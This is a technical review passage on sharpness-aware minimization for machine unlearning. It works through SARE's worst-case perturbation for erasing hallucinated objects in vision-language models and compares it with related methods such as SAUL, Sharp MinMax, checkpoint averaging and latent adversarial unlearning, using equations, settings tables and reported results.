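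The gradient along x grows by about 50%, while the gradient along y grows by only 0.5%. The update at the original weights therefore corrects the steep direction more strongly than ordinary training does. With a learning rate of 0.005, an ordinary step moves x from 0.1 to 0.05, and a step with the perturbed gradient moves it to about 0.025. Both leave y at roughly 0.995. Including the term that SAM omits would change the perturbed gradient only from (14.98, 1.005) to (15.00, 1.003).

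The loss in this example has the same curvature everywhere, so the example cannot show it becoming flatter. In a neural network, the curvature varies, so training may reach a region where it is lower.

### What the assumptions leave out

A single step can miss the direction that raises the loss most. Suppose the toy weights are (0, 1), at the bottom of the steep valley. The gradient is then (0, 1), so δ* points only along y and raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.55. The worst change within the same radius runs mostly along x and raises the loss to 0.63. The single step therefore produces well under half of the largest possible rise, and the perturbed gradient does not show that x is the sensitive weight.

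Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, looked for such errors by plotting the loss around an image classifier's weights during SAM training. The gradient at the perturbed point usually pointed more accurately towards the highest nearby loss than the gradient at the current weights, which may be why SAM works. But it was often inaccurate, and its quality varied a lot during training. Taking more steps does not always help. In a two-dimensional simulation, the gradient after a second step pointed towards a fairly flat area when applied at the original weights. Their fix tests the loss in several directions and uses the direction with the highest loss. It added only about two minutes to a 2.35-hour training run.

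Results from adversarial training give a more serious reason for caution about the one-step solution. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against one-step attacks with a large radius, the networks overfitted to those attacks and had no resistance to attacks with several steps. With a smaller radius, the loss was often close enough to linear for one step to find nearly the same perturbation as many. Unlearning could fail in a similar way if ρ is too large for the linear approximation, since real fine-tuning takes many steps. For text models, Fan and colleagues report that SAM helped with every unlearning method they tried, while *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found only slight and inconsistent improvements against relearning.

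The radius ρ is another simplification. It stays fixed throughout training, and it counts a change of 0.001 equally whether the affected weight is large or tiny. Foret and colleagues found 0.05 to be a good default for image classifiers, whereas Fan and colleagues use 0.01. Fan and colleagues write that 0.001 gave little protection and that 0.1 stopped the model from forgetting properly. In their Harry Potter results, however, the model trained with 0.1 forgot the books just as completely before relearning, but lost more of the knowledge it should have kept. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) questions the fixed radius in SAM more generally. Whatever the value of ρ, the objective guarantees nothing about changes longer than it, and real fine-tuning may go further.

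Assuming that the relearner exactly opposes the forget loss is less restrictive than it looks, because the inner maximum covers every change up to length ρ, whatever its purpose. Someone who fine-tunes the model on medical images, for example, could not raise the forget loss above that maximum while staying within the radius. If the developers could solve the inner problem exactly, the assumption would reduce performance somewhat without weakening protection, since they would be guarding against a change that routine updates might never produce. A one-step estimate does not provide this guarantee. The forget loss also covers only the text in the forget set. New captions could make the model invent a lamp while the imaginary mouse stays unlikely, and the objective would not account for the lamp.

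The objective also doesn't protect useful behaviour after a later change to the weights, since it measures the retain loss only at the unperturbed weights. *SAUL* perturbs the weights separately for each loss, in that loss's worst direction, but still estimates each perturbation with a single step.

The derivation lets δ change any weight, but developers often train and perturb only some of them. Fan and colleagues tested this with RMU, an unlearning method that changes three of a text model's 32 layers, while relearning could change all 32. They think this mismatch helps explain why RMU resisted relearning less well than NPO, even with SAM added. Perturbing the first seven layers made RMU more robust than perturbing only the three it trains. EFUF trains only the mapping layers, so a perturbation confined to those layers would not cover later changes to the language model.

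## Applying the worst-case perturbation to hallucinated objects

SARE changes EFUF only by computing the gradient of the forget loss after a simulated relapse, a small weight change that makes a hallucination more likely. Fang and colleagues keep EFUF's data and its three losses. As in EFUF, training updates only the mapping layers between the vision encoder and the language model, and the simulated relapse is limited to these layers too. For a photograph of a desk with a laptop but no mouse, the relapse changes the mapping layers' output so that the language model becomes more likely to mention a mouse. The language model's weights, which hold the association between laptops and mice, stay the same.

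### The objective and its gradient

EFUF minimises L_pos + λ1·L_neg + λ2·L_sent, where L_neg is the forget loss and the other two terms make up the retain loss. If θ stands for the weights of the mapping layers alone, SARE's objective is

minimise over θ: [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of λ1·L_neg(θ + δ)] + L_pos(θ) + λ2·L_sent(θ)

With the one-step solution δ* for the inner maximum, the combined gradient for the update is

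g = λ1·∇L_neg(θ + δ*) + ∇L_pos(θ) + λ2·∇L_sent(θ)

The weight λ1 does not affect δ*, because rescaling the gradient to length ρ would cancel it. λ1 only sets how much the perturbed gradient counts in the update. If ρ is zero, δ* is also zero and g equals EFUF's gradient.

### One training step

Suppose the training data include that photograph of a desk, and the model's caption for it mentioned a mouse that isn't there. One step of SARE then goes as follows:

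1. Draw a false clause (about the mouse), a true clause (about the laptop, say) and a whole caption that passed the pipeline's filter.
2. Compute the gradient of L_neg for the false clause at the current weights.
3. Rescale this gradient to length ρ and add it to the weights. The model is now slightly closer to relapse.
4. Compute the gradient of L_neg for the same clause at these shifted weights, and store it.
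5. Subtract the perturbation, which restores the original weights.
6. Compute the gradients of L_pos and L_sent at the original weights.
7. Add the three gradients, weighted by λ1, 1 and λ2, and let the optimiser update the original weights.

AdamW, the optimiser, divides each weight's average recent gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size. Every weight therefore moves by a similar amount, rarely much more than the learning rate of 0.00001. The mapping layers of LLaVA-v1.5-7B hold about 21 million weights. If each moved by the full learning rate, the step would have a length of 0.00001 × √21,000,000, or about 0.046, which is roughly the same as the perturbation radius of 0.05 that Fang and colleagues set.

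The simulated relapse is therefore about the same size as one large step of SARE's training. Later fine-tuning takes many steps, but few of them would point in the most damaging direction.

### Why SARE perturbs only the forget loss

Ordinary SAM would perturb the weights in the direction that raises the total loss most. This could miss the most likely way for hallucinations to return. Training on new captions that correctly mention laptops and mice may make the model more likely to name both objects. That raises L_neg, because the hallucinated mouse becomes more likely, but lowers L_pos, because the real laptop does too. The two effects partly cancel in the total loss, so a search for the worst total would tend to miss that direction. Searching for the perturbation that raises L_neg alone avoids this cancellation.

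Fang and colleagues give the simpler reason that losses measured at the original weights help preserve the abilities the model should keep. The choice also saves computation, because only one of the three gradients has to be computed twice.

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) takes the opposite approach, applying SAM to the data the model should keep and making the loss sharper on the data it should forget. It also finds that SAM loses its usual resistance to fitting noise when it trains on the forget set, so SAM's record in ordinary training is weak evidence for using it on a forget loss. SARE, however, flattens the forget loss to keep the erasure intact when the weights move, and a sharp loss would work against that.

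The forget loss that SARE inherits causes a less obvious problem. Fan and colleagues mainly used NPO in their work on text-only models, but SARE keeps EFUF's plain gradient ascent, whose slope for a token with probability p is 1 − p. If the simulated relapse raises the probability of "mouse" from 0.10 to 0.15, the slope falls from 0.90 to 0.85, so the perturbed gradient pushes against the word slightly less than EFUF's would. Any extra protection must come from how the weights affect the scores, where the curvature may be much stronger.

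### Settings

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights trained and perturbed | Mapping layers only |
| Training data | About 30,000 samples |
| Length of training | One epoch (one pass through the data) |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 0.00001, weight decay 0.05 |
| λ1 (weight of the forget loss) | 0.3 |
| λ2 (weight of the whole-caption loss) | 0.3 |
| ρ (perturbation radius) | 0.05 |

Two of these values are uncertain. The revised version of the paper gives λ2 as 0.3. In another version, Fang and colleagues list 0.2, which is also EFUF's value, among the settings but then select 0.3 in their sensitivity analysis. The size of the training set is also ambiguous. They describe it in one place as about 30,000 triplets, each with a false clause, a true clause and a whole caption, and in another as about 30,000 samples divided among the three sets, which would be a third as much data.

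Fang and colleagues posted the work as a preprint on 23 January 2026, and its record lists no journal or conference. They link to a public code repository, which may contain the values they used.

### Cost

EFUF computes three gradients per training step and SARE computes four. If each took equally long, SARE would need about a third more time. In the revised version, Fang and colleagues report that SARE takes only 1.07 times as long to train as EFUF, helped by cached image embeddings.

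Training never changes the vision encoder, so a program can compute the encoder's output for each photograph once, cache it and reuse it in every later step. The program can use the same cached output to compute the gradients before and after the perturbation, because the perturbed layers come after the encoder.

The rest of the work has to be repeated. At the shifted weights, the mapping layers produce a different converted image, which the language model then has to process. The gradient also has to pass back through the whole language model to reach the mapping layers. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the vision encoder has roughly 0.3 billion parameters and the language model nearly 7 billion, so caching the encoder's output removes only a small part of the arithmetic. A 7% slowdown therefore seems surprisingly low. Loading images and other fixed overhead may take up much of the measured time, or the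 EFUF run may not have used the cache.

One version of the paper also lists as a limitation that the two-step gradient "doubles the training time per iteration". That seems an overestimate, because only the gradient for the false clause is computed twice. The added time is also small in practice. EFUF took three hours to train MiniGPT-4, so a third more would add one hour. Fang and colleagues also found SARE considerably faster than preference training with DPO or unlearning with NPO.

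### Results before any relearning

SARE is meant to make unlearning last, but it also reduced hallucinations more than EFUF before any later fine-tuning. Its CHAIR-S was lower by 7.4 points on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, 6.3 on mPLUG-Owl, 3.5 on MiniGPT-4 and 2.2 on ShareGPT4V. For the last two models, the EFUF figures match those Xing and colleagues published two years earlier, so Fang and colleagues probably copied them instead of running EFUF again. With 1,600 test images, the difference on ShareGPT4V could easily be due to chance.

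SARE's results on POPE's yes-or-no questions varied by model. It scored higher than EFUF on LLaVA (86.7 against 85.9) and ShareGPT4V (91.0 against 88.1), but on mPLUG-Owl it scored 82.3, below both EFUF (83.8) and the untreated model (85.6). On MME, the broad test of perception and reasoning, SARE scored 1506, the highest of the methods that Fang and colleagues compared.

This immediate advantage is a little surprising, because protecting against a worst case usually reduces performance in the normal case. SARE's runs may therefore have differed from EFUF's in more than the perturbation.

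### The ablation and the missing run without a perturbation

Fang and colleagues ran an ablation on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, removing parts of the method to see what each contributes. The EFUF row in the table below comes from their main comparison.

| Training | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Captions with hallucinations (human check) | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 22.1% | 42% | 85.3 |
| Clause losses only (L_pos and L_neg) | 46.1% | 21.8% | 44% | 80.0 |
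| Sentence loss only (L_sent) | 37.8% | 19.7% | 40% | 70.0 |
| EFUF | 41.8% | 18.3% | 24% | 85.9 |
| SARE | 34.4% | 14.7% | 21% | 86.7 |

The clause losses and the sentence loss clearly work better together than separately, but EFUF already combines them, so this result is little evidence of whether the perturbation helps. Fang and colleagues do not say whether the clause-only run used a perturbation.

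The most direct test would be to run SARE's code with ρ = 0, keeping all three losses and every other setting the same. Fang and colleagues don't report such a run. The closest substitute is the comparison with EFUF, which differs from SARE by 7.4 points of CHAIR-S and by three captions out of 100 in the human check.

Part of that difference could come from λ2. If SARE used 0.3 and the EFUF run kept its original 0.2, SARE put 50% more weight on the sentence loss. On this model the sentence loss alone lowered CHAIR-S by 11.6 points, so the extra weight might matter a good deal.

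A run with a very small radius makes the comparison harder to interpret. As ρ shrinks, SARE's results should approach EFUF's. At ρ = 0.01, however, SARE's POPE score was 70.0, nearly 16 points below EFUF's, and people found hallucinations in 35% of its captions, compared with 24% for EFUF. Either a tiny perturbation does unexpected harm, or results vary widely from run to run, or the two programs differ in some other way. A few runs at ρ = 0 would help distinguish these explanations, and each should take only a few hours.

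### Sensitivity to the settings

Fang and colleagues also changed λ1, λ2 and ρ one at a time on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, starting from their defaults of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.05. The untreated model has a CHAIR-S of 49.4% and a POPE score of 85.3.

| Setting changed | CHAIR-S | Captions with hallucinations (human check) | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 29.1% | 18% | 85.9 |
| λ1 = 0.1 | 49.0% | 40% | 87.9 |
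| λ1 = 0.2 | 30.2% | 18% | 73.4 |
| λ1 = 0.4 | 50.4% | 42% | 89.3 |
| λ2 = 0.1 | 50.4% | 42% | 90.0 |
| λ2 = 0.2 | 46.1% | 38% | 79.7 |
| λ2 = 0.4 | 43.8% | 35% | 79.6 |
| ρ = 0.01 | 44.0% | 35% | 70.0 |
| ρ = 0.10 | 29.5% | 19% | 70.6 |
| ρ = 0.15 | 50.2% | 41% | 89.2 |

Doubling the radius from 0.05 to 0.10 barely changes CHAIR-S but lowers the POPE score by 15 points, so the radius seems to have a wider working range when judged on CHAIR-S alone. Only three of the ten settings bring CHAIR-S below 40%, and two of those three have a POPE score at least 11 points below the untreated model's. The default is the only setting that does well on both measures.

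An F1 score of about 70 on POPE can result from very different errors. A model that answers "yes" to every question scores 66.7, while a model that never invents an object but denies nearly half of the objects present scores about 70. The second failure would fit the low CHAIR-S, because a model that overlooks real objects may also invent fewer. Fang and colleagues give only the F1 score for these runs, so the cause is unknown.

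The paper explains the failure at λ1 = 0.4 by saying that too strong a penalty disrupts the model's language and makes it forget valid knowledge. The figures don't fit this explanation well. The run has a higher POPE score than the default, its captions are about as informative, and their overlap with human captions (a BLEU-1 of 43.6) is almost the same as the untreated model's 43.3. Separate runs with λ1 = 0.1, λ2 = 0.1 and ρ = 0.15 produce nearly identical results. In all four runs the model behaves much as if unlearning had little effect, which is a strange outcome for a stronger penalty. In EFUF on ShareGPT4V, the same increase reduced hallucination steeply.

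Such abrupt changes in both directions suggest that chance may play a large part. Small differences in the random order of the training data could decide whether a run succeeds. Repeating each setting several times would test this, but Fang and colleagues report one result per setting and no measure of the spread.

### Two results for the default setting

SARE's default setting has a CHAIR-S of 29.1% in the sensitivity table, but SARE scores 34.4% on the same model in the main comparison. Fang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The human-checked rate (18% and 21%) and the POPE score (85.9 and 86.7) also differ.

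The 5.3-point gap probably doesn't arise from measuring one figure on the 1,600 validation images and the other on the 1,600 test images. Fang and colleagues drew both sets at random, and two random sets of that size would differ that much by chance only about once in a thousand times. The uncertainty about λ2 doesn't explain the gap either. If the main comparison used 0.2, the corresponding figure in the sensitivity table would be 46.1%, which is even further from 34.4%.

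The remaining explanations are a separate training run or an unreported change in the setup. If two runs with the same settings can differ by five points, one run is not enough to establish SARE's 7.4-point lead over EFUF on this model.

### Choosing settings for another model

Someone using SARE on a different model cannot safely assume that the published values, or values close to them, will work. The number of training passes also needs care. On mPLUG-Owl, Fang and colleagues found that one pass reduced hallucinations substantially. Further passes reduced them more, but the POPE score fell sharply. They concluded that the model was losing its ability to recognise what is in an image, so they stop after one pass.

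Some evidence suggests the range is not that narrow. Fang and colleagues describe one set of values for all four of their models, and CHAIR-S fell on each without a large drop in POPE. That would be unlikely if each model needed its own precise settings. The instability may be specific to LLaVA-v1.5-7B, or to the set of runs behind the sensitivity table.

A cautious developer would still try several settings and check each with both captions and yes-or-no questions, which makes the method less appealing. The training data need no human labels, but CHAIR and POPE need images with reliable object annotations, and someone would probably have to create these for hospital scans or a shop's products. Ten trial runs at about three GPU-hours each would also use 30 GPU-hours, more than the 20 that Xing and colleagues give for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

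Choosing ρ is harder still, because it is meant to protect against later weight changes, and every result in the sensitivity table was measured before any such change. A radius of 0.10 may or may not resist relearning better than 0.05. To find out, a developer would have to fine-tune each trial model again and measure how many of the hallucinations return.

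## Other ways to make the forget loss stable under weight changes

SAM protects against a step in one estimated worst direction, and SARE's results change abruptly with the length of that step. Fan and colleagues compared SAM with four other ways to make the forget loss rise more slowly as the weights change. One replaces the worst-case step with random noise, one directly penalises the steepness of the loss, one directly penalises its curvature, and one averages the weights from several points in training.

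### Four alternatives to the worst-case step

Random smoothing replaces the maximum in SAM's objective with an average:

ℓ_RS(θ) = average over δ of ℓ_f(θ + δ)

Each entry of δ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In practice, the program adds noise to the weights, computes the forget loss there and averages over a few draws. Fan and colleagues used three. Since noise is as likely to point uphill as downhill, the slope cancels out in the average. For small σ, what remains is

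ℓ_RS(θ) ≈ ℓ_f(θ) + ½σ²·(sum of the curvatures along all the weights)

Random smoothing therefore penalises curvature, while SAM penalises slope to first order. For the two-weight loss ½(100x² + y²) from the worked example, SAM changes the gradient at (0.1, 1) from (10, 1) to about (14.98, 1.005). Random noise leaves the gradient at (10, 1) on average, because the curvature is the same everywhere and moving the weights cannot reduce it.

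In a model with billions of weights, a random change is also nearly perpendicular to the worst one, so it has to be much longer to do as much damage. Fan and colleagues searched the same range, 0.001 to 0.1, for the noise level and SAM's radius. If the noise levels are standard deviations for single weights, even the smallest gives a random change with a length of about 0.001 × √7,000,000,000, or 84. That is more than 8,000 times SAM's radius of 0.01.

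The gradient-norm penalty minimises the first-order approximation of SAM's objective directly:

ℓ_GP(θ) = ℓ_f(θ) + ρ·‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖

This method replaces the perturbed gradient with an explicit penalty. In the two-weight example, it gives exactly the same gradient as SAM, and with the same small ρ, the two methods should behave alike on a real model too. But Fan and colleagues tried penalty weights from 1 to 10, at least 100 times SAM's 0.01, so they did not compare two versions of the same objective.

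The curvature penalty measures how much the gradient changes over a short step of length μ in its own direction, v:

ℓ_CR(θ) = ℓ_f(θ) + γ·‖∇ℓ_f(θ + μv) − ∇ℓ_f(θ)‖

The difference between the two gradients is roughly μHv, so a constant slope, even a steep one, adds nothing to this penalty, whereas the gradient-norm penalty would count it in full.

Averaging of checkpoints leaves the loss alone and changes which weights the developer keeps. After every few steps, the program updates a running average of the weights:

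θ_avg ← (n·θ_avg + θ_t) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of checkpoints already in the average. Fan and colleagues trained for 125 steps and averaged every fifth checkpoint from step 100, about six checkpoints in total. Averaging needs no extra gradients. They present it as an alternative to SAM but define it using checkpoints from SAM training, so it is unclear whether their averaged run also used SAM.

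### The comparison on a text model

Fan and colleagues added each technique to NPO and unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B-beta, a text-only model. Unlearning effectiveness is one minus the model's accuracy on four-option questions about the subject, so random guessing scores 0.75. They then tested relearning by fine-tuning each model on examples from the forget set, and averaged the results over five random draws of those examples. General accuracy is the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before relearning.

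| Method | General accuracy | Before relearning | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO + SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| NPO + random smoothing | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| NPO + curvature penalty | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| NPO + gradient-norm penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
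| NPO + averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Every variant resisted relearning better than plain NPO, and SAM came first or tied for first in each test. Adding SAM lowered general accuracy by two points. NPO itself lowered it far more, from the 0.58 that *SAUL* reports for the untreated model.

The amount of protection depends on the attack. *SAUL* reports that the untreated model answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly, an effectiveness of 0.36. Relative to that baseline, 20 samples undid 45% of the forgetting with NPO alone but only 11% with SAM added. After 60 samples the figures were 98% and 77%, so SAM mostly delayed the relapse. New examples also did more harm than repeated ones. With SAM, one pass over 60 samples lowered effectiveness to 0.45, while three passes over 20 samples lowered it only to 0.59.

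Averaging looks attractive for light fine-tuning. It came within 0.01 of SAM after 20 samples, had the highest general accuracy and added almost no computation. Most of its advantage was gone after 60 samples or three passes. The table doesn't show the spread between random draws, so gaps of one or two points may mean little.

Fan and colleagues' second result is closer to SARE. They tested GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss, much as EFUF does. After 20 samples, its effectiveness fell from 0.73 to 0.45 without SAM and from 0.72 to 0.65 with it. After 60 samples, effectiveness was 0.36 without SAM and 0.44 with it. General accuracy was slightly higher with SAM (0.46 against 0.43). The perturbation can therefore help even when the forget loss is plain gradient ascent, at least for text.

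The benefit was smaller on news articles. NPO reduced a measure of word-for-word recall from 58.3 to 0, but relearning raised it to 56.6, or to 51.5 when NPO was combined with SAM. Fine-tuning on unrelated data is a more relevant test for routine updates. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned on news items, maths problems and film reviews, and NPO with SAM retained more of its forgetting than plain NPO each time.

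### Flat for retention, sharp for forgetting

All of these variants try to flatten the forget loss. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Haoran Tang and Rajiv Khanna make it sharper instead. They noticed that when image classifiers unlearned by gradient ascent, SAM preserved other abilities better than ordinary training did but often forgot the chosen images less completely. Their method, Sharp MinMax, therefore treats preserving abilities and forgetting images separately.

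It first passes the forget data through the model and records how strongly each weight's gradient responds. The weights with the largest gradients become the forget part, and the rest become the retain part. Training applies SAM to the retain loss in the retain part. In the forget part, it minimises

ℓ_f(θ) − [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) − ℓ_f(θ)]

The bracket is the sharpness of the forget loss. Because it is subtracted, minimizing the objective favors a sharper loss. Tang and Khanna write a general loss L, but the formula only produces forgetting if L is low when the model has forgotten. To a first approximation, the objective is ℓ_f − ρ·‖∇ℓ_f‖, while SAM has a plus sign instead of the minus. In the two-weight example, this changes the gradient from (10, 1) to about (5.02, 0.995), so training takes smaller steps in the steep direction.

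Tang and Khanna used a single score that compares a model's accuracy on retained, forgotten and new images with that of a model retrained without the forgotten ones. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 classifier scored 83.8% with gradient ascent, 84.6% with SAM added and 87.7% with Sharp MinMax. Most of the gain came from images the model had memorised strongly. Splitting the weights did not help on its own, since the split version with ordinary gradient steps scored 80.2%.

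The method's effect on relearning is harder to judge, because relearning was not Tang and Khanna's main focus and they tested image classifiers. They report that Sharp MinMax remained robust, although a sharp forget loss might be expected to rise quickly during later fine-tuning. They explain that relearning affected only the sharp region, in weights largely separate from those that support retained abilities. They also found that SAM made other methods more resistant to relearning.

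Deliberate sharpening seems a poor fit for hallucinations. Tang and Khanna recommend it for removing specific examples, where overfitting to those examples is useful, but they still want good generalisation when the target is an abstract concept. Hallucinating a mouse that isn't in the image is closer to an abstract concept than to a specific example. A model that had overfitted to a few thousand false clauses could avoid all of them and still describe a nonexistent mouse in a new photograph of a desk.

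### When "min-max" means a step towards forgetting

*Unlearning-Aware Minimization*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, also describes a min-max method that perturbs the weights to maximise the forget loss. The similarity to SARE is misleading. Its outer step minimises the retain loss, using gradients from the perturbed weights. In symbols, the objective appears to be

minimise over θ: ℓ_r(θ + δ*), where δ* maximises the forget loss within ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

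The direction of δ* depends on the sign convention. Maximising the forget loss simulates a relapse under SARE's convention but moves the weights towards forgetting under *SAUL*'s.

The abstract of *Unlearning-Aware Minimization* does not define the sign of the forget loss, but *SAUL*'s convention, in which a higher loss means more forgetting, is much more plausible. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which a perturbation maximises the forget loss and training minimises the retain loss at the perturbed point. Its own method then amplifies that perturbation into the forgetting step, which makes sense only under *SAUL*'s convention. Under the opposite convention, training would tune the model's useful abilities at weights where the forgotten content had returned, which would be a strange aim for an unlearning method.

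Suppose the model gives "mouse" a probability of 0.10 for a photograph that shows only a laptop. SARE moves to weights that raise the probability to perhaps 0.15, then computes how to lower it from there. *Unlearning-Aware Minimization* apparently moves to weights that lower the probability to perhaps 0.07, then computes how to keep the description of the laptop accurate.

A first-order approximation shows what the second approach achieves. If v is the direction in which forgetting increases fastest, then

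ℓ_r(θ + δ*) ≈ ℓ_r(θ) + ρ·(v·∇ℓ_r(θ))

The last term is positive when forgetting damages retained abilities. Minimising it favours weights where the model can forget with little damage. The objective does not measure the loss in the opposite direction, in which relearning would move the model, so there is no direct reason to expect the model to resist relearning. The reported tests covered image classifiers and multiple-choice questions for text models.

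*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* tries to reduce the damage further. When the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions, a step towards forgetting also raises the retain loss. The method therefore permits only perturbations at right angles to the retain gradient. The best of these comes from subtracting the part of the forget gradient g_f that lies along the retain gradient g_r:

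h = g_f − (g_f·g_r / ‖g_r‖²)·g_r, and δ* = ρ·h / ‖h‖

For a small step, this leaves the retain loss almost unchanged. In vision tests, the method came closer to a retrained model's accuracy than the other methods compared, but in language tests it was only competitive. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) addresses the same conflict by favouring weights where the gradients for forgetting and retention agree. Both methods aim to balance forgetting and retention better rather than to prevent relapse.

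### Forgetting only up to a threshold

*SAUL*, by Choi, Yang and Park, does simulate relapse, but it also gives training a point at which to stop forgetting, which gradient ascent lacks. In the sign convention used for SARE, *SAUL* replaces the weighted sum of losses with a constraint:

minimise over θ: ℓ_r(θ), subject to −ℓ_f(θ) ≥ α

The main experiment set α, the required training loss on the unwanted text, to 10. If that is an average per token, the model must give the unwanted tokens a typical probability of about 1 in 22,000.

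The constraint applies at the perturbed weights, so it should hold even after a small simulated relapse. With *SAUL*'s separate perturbation for the retain loss, the full problem is

minimise over θ, maximise over λ ≥ 0: [maximum over δ_r of ℓ_r(θ + δ_r)] + λ·(α + [maximum over δ_f of ℓ_f(θ + δ_f)])

Here λ controls how hard training pushes towards forgetting. After each perturbation, the program updates it with

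λ ← max(0, λ + μ·[α + ℓ_f(θ + δ_f)])

Suppose α is 10, μ is 0.001 and λ is 0.005. If the training loss on the unwanted text is 4 at the perturbed weights, the bracket equals 6 and λ rises to 0.011. If the loss later reaches 22, the bracket equals −12 and λ falls to zero. The program then skips the forgetting update until the constraint fails again. It also keeps separate AdamW statistics for forgetting and retention, so gradients from one task do not distort the step sizes for the other.

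Choi and colleagues tested the parts separately on a text model with about one billion parameters, using TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Every version in the table forgot the chosen authors almost completely. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on three sets of questions it should still answer.

| Version | Score on retained knowledge |
|---|---|
| Full *SAUL* | 72.8 |
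| Without the constraint | 57.3 |
| Without the forget-side perturbation | 66.0 |
| Without either | 61.2 |

The perturbation lowered the score when training had no stopping point but raised it when the constraint was present. The simulated relapse may keep training pushing on the forget loss after the model has forgotten enough, which damages related knowledge. Something similar could explain the low POPE scores in some of SARE's runs, although nobody has tested this.

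*SAUL* did not always score highest. When Choi and colleagues increased the share of authors to forget from 1% to 10%, a version of Sharp MinMax with the same kind of constraint scored 82.0 and *SAUL* scored 76.9.

On the hazardous-knowledge test, *SAUL* kept an MMLU accuracy of 0.542, compared with 0.414 for Choi and colleagues' version of the method from Fan and colleagues. This gap probably overstates the difference between the methods, because Fan and colleagues reported 0.57 when they added SAM to RMU on the same model, though with weaker forgetting. Choi and colleagues used a radius of only 0.000005 for Fan and colleagues' method in this test, and they acknowledge that the constraint alone cannot explain the gap.

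*SAUL* does not test relearning, and its limitations section offers no guarantee against it. The evidence therefore supports using the method to preserve abilities, but not yet to prevent relearning.

A threshold could still be useful for hallucinations because it would replace λ1, the fixed weight on SARE's forget loss, which produced erratic results when Fang and colleagues varied it. However, a threshold on the average loss can hide failures. If half of the false clauses had a training loss of 20 and the other half a loss near zero, the average would meet a threshold of 10, but the model would still readily produce the second half.

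### Perturbations, costs and multimodal tests

The compute requirements below are relative to ordinary unlearning. Choi and colleagues timed Sharp MinMax and *SAUL* on a three-billion-parameter text model. Their baseline took 164 seconds, Sharp MinMax (without the split into two sets of weights) took 232, and *SAUL* took 267.

| Method | What is perturbed | Direction | Cost | Tried on a multimodal model? |
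|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM on the forget loss | Weights | Towards relapse | One extra gradient | Yes, in SARE |
| Random smoothing | Weights | Random | Two extra gradients with three noise samples | No, text only |
| Gradient-norm penalty | Nothing | None; penalises slope | A second-derivative product | No, text only |
| Curvature penalty | Weights, to measure curvature | Towards relapse | An extra gradient and second-derivative products | No, text only |
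| Checkpoint averaging | Nothing | None | One stored copy of the weights | No, text only |
| Sharp MinMax | Retain and forget weights separately | Towards higher retain loss; towards relapse, but rewarding the rise | About 41% more time | No, image classifiers and text |
| *Unlearning-Aware Minimization* | Weights | Apparently towards forgetting | Probably no extra gradient if one step suffices | No, image classifiers and text |
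| *SAUL* | Weights, separately for each loss | Towards higher retain loss; towards relapse | About 63% more time | No, text only |

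## Simulating relapse in activations or over several training steps

The methods covered so far simulate a relapse through one small change to the weights. Other methods simulate it by altering the activations (the internal vectors a model computes as it processes an input) or the input image, or by running dozens of fine-tuning steps within each training step. Of the methods below, only AUVIC has results on a multimodal model, and it erases people's identities rather than hallucinations.

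### Perturbing the activations

*Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, AAAI 2025) introduces Latent Adversarial Unlearning, which guards against hostile prompts, not later fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues first made text-only models forget facts about targets such as J. K. Rowling, then searched automatically for text that brought the answers back when added to a question. This raised recall by up to 15 points, to about 55 on a scale of 100. They describe the result as recovering forgotten knowledge in 55.2% of questions, but that figure seems to include what the models still recalled without an attack.

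Searching through possible prompts is slow. Any hostile prompt must work by changing the activations, so the method perturbs those directly:

minimise over θ: average over forget examples of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ κ of ℓ_f(θ, δ)] + λ·ℓ_r(θ)

Here δ is a vector added to the activations at one layer, and κ limits its length. Each batch of training has two stages:

1. **Attack.** The program freezes the weights and adds δ at layer 4. It then takes six gradient steps on δ, each making the forgotten answer more likely.
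2. **Defence.** The program keeps δ in place and updates the weights to make the answer unlikely again.

The two variants differ only in the forget loss, which is gradient ascent in AdvGA and NPO in AdvNPO. The table gives recall scores for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, where "neighbouring" means related facts that the model should keep. The last two rows add a retain loss that keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's.

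| Method | Target facts (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| AdvNPO with retain loss | 19.5 | 69.4 |

The perturbation helps NPO far more than it helps gradient ascent. A likely reason is that NPO's gradient shrinks as the unwanted text becomes less probable, and the perturbation restores the gradient by making that text probable again. Gradient ascent's gradient does not shrink in this way. SARE uses gradient ascent, so the smaller improvement is the more relevant result for SARE.

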